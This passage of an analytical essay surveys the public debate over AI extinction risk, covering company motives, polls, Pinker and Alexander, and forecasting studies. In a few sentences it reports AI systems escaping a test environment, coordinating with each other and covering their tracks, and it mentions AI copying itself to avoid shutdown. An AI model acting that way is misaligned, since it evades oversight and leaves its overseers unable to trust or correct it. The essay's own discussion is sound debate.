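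Critics disagree about what the companies hope to gain. GZERO Media points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, so they profit when people think their models are all-powerful. It also suggests that they want development to slow because they are struggling to finance and build data centres. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, by contrast, claims that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly do not want AI slowed or stopped. It says they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue about how to build it rather than whether to. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that people treat the developers' alarm either as proof that the danger is serious or as a sign that the developers want relief from a ruinously expensive race.

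A company could have several of these motives at once. But if a critic treats its warnings as advertising, its calls for delay as a way to save money, and any reassurance as salesmanship, nothing the company says could be evidence against the theory that it speaks out of self-interest. It would be more useful to ask what a company would do if it believed its warnings but would not do if it were only advertising.

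There is some evidence of that kind. In the weeks around Coxon's resignation, OpenAI withheld its latest model because of safety concerns, according to the Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026). Withholding a product forgoes revenue, which makes promotion a less likely motive. The same editorial mentions that an Anthropic regulatory filing warned of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weaker evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes, because lawyers tend to put every conceivable risk into such documents. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when they talk to the press, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were hyping the risk. Outsiders cannot check what he heard in private, but his former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and added that Anthropic did not yet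 have a plan for aligning superintelligence, an admission unlikely to help promote the company.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, turns regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Andrew Ng had accused large technology companies of something similar in 2023, saying that fear of extinction helped those who would rather not compete with freely available models.

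Sacks was right that Anthropic had lobbied for regulation. But the California law it supported in 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic and not to start-ups, so the law is a poor way to hold start-ups back, although it might still hurt a company just above the threshold more than a giant. The industry has also been divided over regulation. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Liron Shapira lists for discussion the news that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, decided to back out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against strict regulation of AI. Brockman had already funded that campaign, so he was presumably not relying on regulators to protect his company.

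Even a proven case of capture would not change the danger. The chemical company DuPont came to support limits on ozone-destroying gases in the late 1980s, when it stood to profit from the substitutes. Its rivals had reason to be suspicious, but the damage to the ozone layer was real.

### What a motive can show

In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan told Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction. This comes close to the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of its origin. Atomic bombs also appeared in fiction first, and that was no evidence of whether they would work. H. G. Wells described them in a 1914 novel, which Leo Szilard read in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

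Kaplan has a defensible point nearby. If most people fear AI because they have seen films about it, then the number of frightened people is no evidence of danger. They would be frightened whether or not the danger was real. The point does not touch someone who gives other reasons, as Mounk did when he reminded Kaplan that AI systems had escaped a closed test environment, coordinated with each other and covered their tracks. (Mounk also mentioned a suggestion that AI models might learn from all the fiction in their training data how machines are supposed to behave. If so, science fiction would be one of the causes of the danger.)

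A speaker's motive matters when we have to take their word. If a company would issue a warning for commercial reasons whether or not the danger was real, then by the ratio used earlier for counting experts, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Someone who learns that a warning was only an advertisement should therefore return to whatever they thought before they heard it. Many who make the hype accusation instead treat the discovery as a reason to think there is no danger.

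Readers can check an argument's premises, and whether those premises are true doesn't depend on who states them. But someone with a stake in the conclusion can still mislead by choosing which true premises to mention. So a motive is a reason to look for what has been left out, even when the argument is valid. Readers of METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic faced this problem of missing information, because the company had redacted the most important evidence.

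### Machinists and anti-machinists

Russell's account of tribalism in *Human Compatible* draws on Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In the novel, a scholar convinces many of his countrymen that machines will one day replace them, and the country splits into machinists and anti-machinists. The two sides fight a civil war that kills half the population. The anti-machinists win, destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and wipe out all trace of the opposition. Russell sees milder forms of the same division in disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and fears that the debate over AI is becoming divided in the same way.

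In his account, the question of how to manage a technology becomes one of whether people are for or against it. Supporters then find it hard to admit any risk, because their opponents can quote the admission. Opponents find it hard to admit that a risk has a remedy, because that weakens the case for a ban. A member of either camp who says "there is a risk, and here is how to reduce it" concedes the other side's main point and looks like a traitor, so the people with the most useful things to say have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Something like this happened to the British environmentalist Mark Lynas, who had destroyed trial plots of genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Some of his old allies turned on him when he announced in 2013 that he had been wrong about the crops.

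Russell argues that ignoring risks destroys benefits, and his example is the countries that gave up nuclear power, or planned to, after accidents such as Chernobyl. The example is awkward for him because coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting Chernobyl. Someone who thinks those countries overreacted could conclude instead that dwelling on catastrophe can frighten the public out of a useful technology. Both lessons can be true, and a supporter of AI who remembers what happened to nuclear power may be wary of safety talk for reasons that have little to do with loyalty.

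His evidence that tribalism moved the skeptics is thin. In the article based on his book he says only that he suspects it, and his example is a single sentence in the 2016 AI100 report saying that superhuman robots are probably impossible. He finds it telling that AI researchers would defend their field by saying it will never reach its goal. That is a strange defence, but researchers who sincerely doubted that such robots were possible would have written the same sentence, and a panel writing an overview might well leave out its reasons. The sentence therefore hardly favours one explanation over the other.

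Testimony from people who changed their minds would be better evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke of "crazy people" in 2015, wrote in 2023 that researchers find it psychologically hard to accept that their own work might do harm. This supports Russell's other explanation, the wish to be rid of an uncomfortable problem, more than tribalism. But it is one man's experience, described after he changed his mind.

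Russell mostly avoids doing what he condemns, because he objects that the panel gave no evidence before he guesses at a motive. The objection doesn't depend on the guess being right. C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to an explanation of how he came to be so silly. Lewis thought the explanation could be interesting, but only after someone had shown the error.

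The guess does some harm anyway. Russell ends the article by asking the AI community to stop its "descent into tribal name-calling", but a researcher who has just read that tribalism probably explains his opinion may feel that he has been called a name. He also has no good way to reply, because a loyal member of the tribe would deny it too.

### Is "denialism" a fair word?

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy define AI risk denialism as dismissing the idea that the dangers even exist, and AI risk skepticism as accepting that AI could do harm but questioning how much. Skeptics in their sense also want more research. The distinction is useful, and most of the people this debate has made famous would not count as denialists under it. Pinker, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all say that AI can do serious harm.

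Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy then blur the distinction between skepticism and denial. They write that denialists think AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, or that the chance of harm is negligible. A person could reach either conclusion by weighing the evidence, and either might be true, so calling them denial settles the dispute by definition. They also sort skeptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presumes that every argument in the survey is mistaken. In their introduction, they promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later they admit, more sensibly, that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a skeptic has an ulterior motive.

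In other sciences the word has a stricter meaning. Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee, writing about public health in 2009, defined denialism as the use of rhetoric to create the appearance of a debate where there is none, with the aim of rejecting something on which a scientific consensus exists. They had in mind people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or that smoking causes cancer. They listed five signs:

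- alleging a conspiracy among the scientists;
- relying on fake experts;
- picking out favourable studies;
- demanding a standard of proof that research cannot meet;
- misrepresenting opponents or using logical fallacies.

By Diethelm and McKee's definition, a denialist fakes a debate where there is a consensus. Nobody can yet be a denialist about extinction from AI, because there is no consensus and the debate is real. In the surveys described earlier, researchers' estimates of the probability range from near zero to very high. The Korea Times cites the International AI Safety Report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Stanford's AI Index as evidence that experts have no consensus on extinction. This lack of consensus is no more comforting than it is alarming, though the newspaper offers it as a reason for calm.

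A person who says the chance is exactly zero contradicts most of the researchers surveyed. But their median of 5% summarizes guesses. The consensus on smoking rests on decades of studies that tracked deaths among smokers, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI.

The five signs are still worth watching for, and they appear on both sides. Dismissing the risk because calculators have not taken over the world is a logical fallacy, and some versions of the hype accusation resemble a conspiracy theory. On the other side, Russell asks skeptics to explain why superintelligent systems will *necessarily* remain under human control, a standard nobody could meet for any technology. People who quote the 10% survey median and leave out the 5% one are picking favourable results. Naming the particular fault would be fairer than calling anyone a denialist, a word that also likens its target to Holocaust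 deniers.

The Korea Times editorial is dismissive of extinction risk, but it also calls on Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clarify who is liable for harm, and fund alignment research. Many people who put the risk of extinction at 20% would support all three measures, so the label would predict little about someone's views on policy.

### Pinker and Alexander

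In their exchange in the autumn of 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander disagreed partly about whether they were having an argument or trading insults. They had already disagreed about the language model GPT-3, in emails among several scientists and writers that Scott Aaronson (2022) described in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

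In September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter in Quillette. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, which follows a report in The Decoder, he called such debates a spectator sport and argued that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he thinks the way to deal with them is careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

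Alexander answered with his own open letter, saying he would first address Pinker's arguments and then impugn his honour.

Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that a word can be vague in borderline cases and still useful in clear ones. People may disagree about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than both. Similarly, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and if the improvement continues, later models will at some point be more intelligent than people.

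Alexander also cites research in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. This factor resembles *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in human IQ scores, which Pinker has defended. But Pinker had already explained why he thought *g* was irrelevant in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, quoted in Richard Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. He compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better suspension too, but he argued that this correlation doesn't explain how engines work and that extrapolating from it to a "supervehicle" is fantasy.

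Pinker is right that a correlation among existing systems does not guarantee that something far beyond them is possible. Alexander doesn't need a guarantee, because he can point to a record of improvement from one model to the next. In 2022, GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander correctly expected later models to manage it, while Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they would not. Bringing this up tests Pinker's way of thinking about intelligence by what it led him to expect, and is not a personal attack. Pinker himself admits to having underestimated the models. His point about experiments holds up better. A machine that has to grow cells or build prototypes to learn something must wait for the results, however clever it is. That would slow it down, though it might not stop it.

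All of this concerns whether superintelligence is possible. Pinker's other argument, that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things, concerns whether it would be dangerous. He once wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". With the word "project", Pinker is guessing where the fear comes from, and that guess can be put aside. The rest of his claim is close to Bostrom's view that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell accepts this too, but replies that power would still be useful to a machine with no interest in it, whatever the machine's goal. So Pinker needs a reason why capable machines would not seek power as a means, and their lack of male hormones is not one. He might say that engineers do not build machines to pursue one goal at any cost, which would address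 Russell's argument.

Alexander also attacks Pinker personally. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", jokes that he proposed a debate because California law forbids duels, and says it would be satisfying to watch Pinker squirm on a stage. According to Alexander, Pinker denied making personal attacks and apologised for any accidental offence. Pinker's 2023 line about "membership" was at least a dig, though. In his Quillette letter, he also found it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release AI came from the community that had warned about it. This remark is about people, but the fact it cites carries some weight. If those who feared AI most went on to found companies that build it, one may doubt their judgement about consequences without doubting their description of the danger.

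Alexander had given better advice in an earlier essay, a passage of which Pablo Stafforini preserves in *Steven Pinker*. In it, Alexander made fun of people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI, and told them to treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and to evaluate the ideas. On that view, Pinker's honour is irrelevant to the discussion. Alexander could answer that many readers take a famous professor's word for things, so it matters whether Pinker is careful about what he says. That is a fair reason to criticise Pinker's accuracy, but not to want to see him squirm.

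### What Coxon could and could not tell us

Marcus published his post two days after Coxon's thread. In the title, he rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Before arguing the point, he corrects several claims about Coxon. He says some people lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, perhaps after reading an inaccurate AI-written profile, and that Coxon was called a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone had also called Coxon an entry-level employee, which Marcus thinks is absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

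Coxon spent about three years at the two companies, so he could say what many of his colleagues believed. Marcus finds that part of his account credible and disturbing, and he finds it terrifying that people who think a technology may kill everyone have found justifications for continuing to build it. But Marcus sees less reason to think that they understand how the world works outside their own specialty, so their fear is poor evidence of what AI will do, even if Coxon describes it accurately.

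Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes mostly left-leaning critics of AI reacting by reflex that the companies were just trying to scare people. The writer shares the critics' distrust of the industry and suspects they may be partly right, but warns that this response fits their existing assumptions too well. People on the pro-AI side also react by reflex. Shapira links to a May 2026 essay by Robert Wright about a lobby that smeared Senator Bernie Sanders and the scientists Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China.

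Marcus takes part in the quarrel himself. He calls Coxon an apparent "card-carrying member" of the party of "Doomers", and says that this party has no idea how to bring about change in the real world. He also claims that a decade of their warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that AI might kill everyone and put in billions more. He may be right that the warnings helped the companies, though it is difficult to separate that effect from the effect of their rapidly growing revenue. If he is right, that is a reason to word warnings carefully, and even true warnings may need that care.

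His main argument has nothing to do with political parties. He asks how every human being would end up dead even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged. People live in a great many places, and he thinks the worriers underrate people and know very little about how wars work. He took the details of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seriously and reviewed them at length, whereas by his account a New York Times reviewer dismissed the book as being like Scientology. He thought the weakest part was its explanation of how AI would exterminate humanity.

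This is a strong objection to predictions that everyone will be dead by a given year, but a weaker one to the broader worry about existential risk, which includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future. A machine could take that control without finding and killing everyone in the last villages.

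## How divided are the camps, and does contact between them help?

If people's views on AI came mainly from group loyalty, we would expect those views to follow existing divisions, such as party lines, and to stay the same after people heard the other side's reasons. Polls, voting records, co-authorship data and a few experiments give some idea of whether this happens.

### What voters think

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the headlines. The margin of error was two points overall and larger within each party. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives these results by party:

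| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| Opposed to a new data centre in their own community | 81% | 76% | 58% |

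Democrats and Republicans were 16 points apart on extinction, about half their gap on inequality. Most Democrats did not call the risk of extinction high, and about a quarter of Republicans did, so party is a poor guide to who fears it. More than half of Republicans wanted more regulation, even though President Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax". The gaps between the parties need not come from loyalty, since Democrats tend to favour regulating business in general.

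Loyalty is easier to see when the question names a politician. Among Republicans who identify with the MAGA movement, 80% approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Among Democrats, 92% disapproved.

The number of worried people depends heavily on the wording. A third of Americans in the ABC poll saw a "high risk" of extinction. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two results are compatible, because a person can be concerned about something they think unlikely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

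A poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). About eight in ten, including majorities of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

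Support for AI rules extends beyond the United States. In a British survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey.

People think about AI less often than these figures might suggest. In Gallup's polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Many respondents may not have a firm position yet, so the parties could still divide them. In April 2026, Americans who trusted one party more than the other on AI were split roughly evenly between the two. By October the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, but 49% of Americans trusted neither party.

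### What politicians and donors have done

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Rice agree on so little else that they presumably did not sign out of party loyalty. They may have had different reasons for wanting a ban, though, since the statement did not require them to share one.

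The sharpest political division over AI may be inside Trump's coalition. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) contrasts a "tech right", which wants the United States to develop AI without restrictions and stay ahead of China, with a populist right that distrusts the companies Trump has allied himself with. The tech right includes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the political committee Leading the Future with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

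Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI safeguards and is led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one. Both sides set up separate committees to support Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that neither party had a settled position on AI.

Axios reported that Trump rejected new guardrails in September 2026, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, he and executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and Trump called it a "constitution" for the companies to police themselves. Federal policy was still largely voluntary after the midterm elections in November. According to TVW, Trump had signed executive orders to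 limit state regulation, and developers were letting intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release, though no law required every company to do so.

### Two research communities

Researchers are also divided between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep very capable systems under control, while ethics researchers mostly study the harm that existing systems do, such as discrimination. Someone can study discrimination and also fear extinction, so this division differs from the one between people worried about existential risk and skeptics. But critics on the ethics side often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from their subject.

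Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Of these links, 83.1% were between authors in the same community.

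Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. The figure was 21.5% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so the separation is real but not enormous. They stress that the connections are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the communities. But with shuffled labels that share was still 52.9%, so most of the dependence on a few people comes from how co-authorship works in this field rather than from hostility between safety and ethics.

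Co-authorship is also a poor measure of tribalism. Heart surgeons seldom write papers with dermatologists, but not because they distrust each other. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords. Many researchers therefore know both subjects, even if they usually work with the same people.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

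The definitions explain part of the contrast. Silva assigned each paper to one field and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so a paper about discrimination would normally count as ethics. But the definitions don't explain why safety grew so much faster. Safety's growth also doesn't show that it took researchers or money from ethics, because the number of papers at these conferences nearly tripled over the same years.

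### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some of the people worried about extinction have explicitly ranked it above present harms. Silva records that when Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true of extinction, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between a certain harm and an uncertain catastrophe. Someone who studies surveillance could understandably take his answer as dismissive.

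In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about AI's other harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. Others read headlines about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

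Participants who read about existential risk became more inclined to think AI could cause it. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become less inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating also rose, by 0.18 points.

One result did suggest that the extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, the ratings were an estimated 0.11 points higher, though by a rough calculation from the published figures, the data are also consistent with a drop of up to about 0.2 points.

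The ABC poll supports the same conclusion. After a month of news about extinction, 73% of Americans still saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, compared with 33% for extinction.

These findings are evidence against the idea that fear of extinction replaces readers' other worries, but they don't show what happens to scarce resources. A survey respondent can give every danger a high rating, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a foundation has a fixed budget. The experiments also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, not after months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

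Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in the autumn of 2026, the summer's attacks by AI agents received far less attention than Coxon's resignation and his prediction of extinction. If so, journalists gave more space to a speculative danger than to an actual break-in. But the resignation may have added to the total coverage of AI, taking space that might otherwise have gone to the elections rather than to the attacks.

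Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction attracts investment, which then makes present harms worse. Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the pace of development then made more people worry about extinction. They accept that executives can distract from current harms by resisting regulation and promising to regulate themselves, but executives can do that without mentioning extinction.

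### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the project, and Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) later presented it in *Risk Analysis*.

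Their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said the arguments they had heard did not cause the change. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

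The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case was not an obvious cause of the disagreement. But one reader of the results pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own account, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission matters because someone who starts from that point will ask why humanity should survive, while someone who starts from the historical record will ask why it should suddenly die out.

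The groups did start with different assumptions. Skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group compared AI with the arrival of humans, which had often led to the extinction of large mammals. This group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, whereas skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

By the end, four disagreements remained:

- how long AI will take to far exceed human ability in every relevant field;
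- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, since most of the disagreement was not about the next few years.

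Both groups also thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group's median was 88%. But the skeptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many of these skeptics therefore took the problem seriously but expected it to arrive much later.

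The study doesn't show that argument never works. It had only 22 participants, the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and no comparison group spent eight weeks without talking to the other side. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the concerned participants, who may therefore not be typical of everyone who is worried.

Social influence may have played some part. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about the risk. That could be conformity, but it could also be good sense, since when well-informed people change their minds, it is evidence that they have learned something. We can't tell from the study which it was.

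### Agreement without a shared forecast

Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan to look for points that get lost in heated debate. Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone and about a 70% chance that it would cause some sort of catastrophe. Members of his group, the AI Futures Project, later debated both Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and in 2025 still disputed six of their main claims.

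Later that year, writers from both sides published a joint statement of what they agreed on. They wrote that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI appeared, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments needed to be better able to understand what the companies were doing. They also thought it would be bad if a company's AI rapidly improved itself in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

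The statement achieved more than the forecasters' eight weeks did, largely because its task was easier. Its authors could agree about what would follow from strong AGI while disagreeing about whether it was close. They also already agreed on transparency and incident reporting before writing it, so contact may have revealed more agreement than it created. The agreement is still useful to legislators, who can adopt those measures without first choosing between the two forecasts.

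### A broader movement

After Coxon's resignation, Narayanan and Kapoor argued for a safety movement that people could join without believing in extinction by AI. They complained that the public was hearing only that the danger was real and imminent, or that the people warning of it were lying for commercial reasons. They suggested a third possibility, that the warnings were sincere but wrong and made useful safety work harder. Someone who holds this view can disagree with Coxon without accusing him of lying.

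Narayanan and Kapoor share one of the concerned group's central complaints, that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Before COVID-19, an international panel estimated that most countries could prepare for pandemics for one or two dollars per person per year, but governments did not act on most such advice, even after the pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor credit effective altruists with drawing attention to such problems, and they think the possibility of swarms of AI agents disrupting the whole internet deserves study. But they see AI as amplifying existing dangers, so they would strengthen defences against disease and hacking instead of relying mainly on alignment.

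Their claim that extinction warnings are counterproductive has mixed support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. But the warnings may still influence the few people who run AI companies. Texas Public Radio reports that Coxon's warning prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others to call for a slowdown.

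Some people who take existential risk seriously also want a wider movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, although many more residents were angry with AI companies. The article argues that the safety field may need a broader base to achieve its goals.

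It also describes violence at the edge of a small movement. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. In 2015 Bengio feared that people who believed AI was extremely dangerous might target people who work in the field. That fear now looks less far-fetched, though one suspect's alleged actions are not evidence of what most worried people would do.

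A broad movement poses a problem for people who expect superintelligence, because better hospitals and safer software will not be enough if AI can soon defeat ordinary defences. The AI Futures Project had already argued in 2025 that control without alignment would fail. Some people in AI safety also worry that alliances between groups with different aims will backfire. For example, neighbours who oppose a data centre can march with people who fear extinction, but will be satisfied if the company builds it somewhere else.
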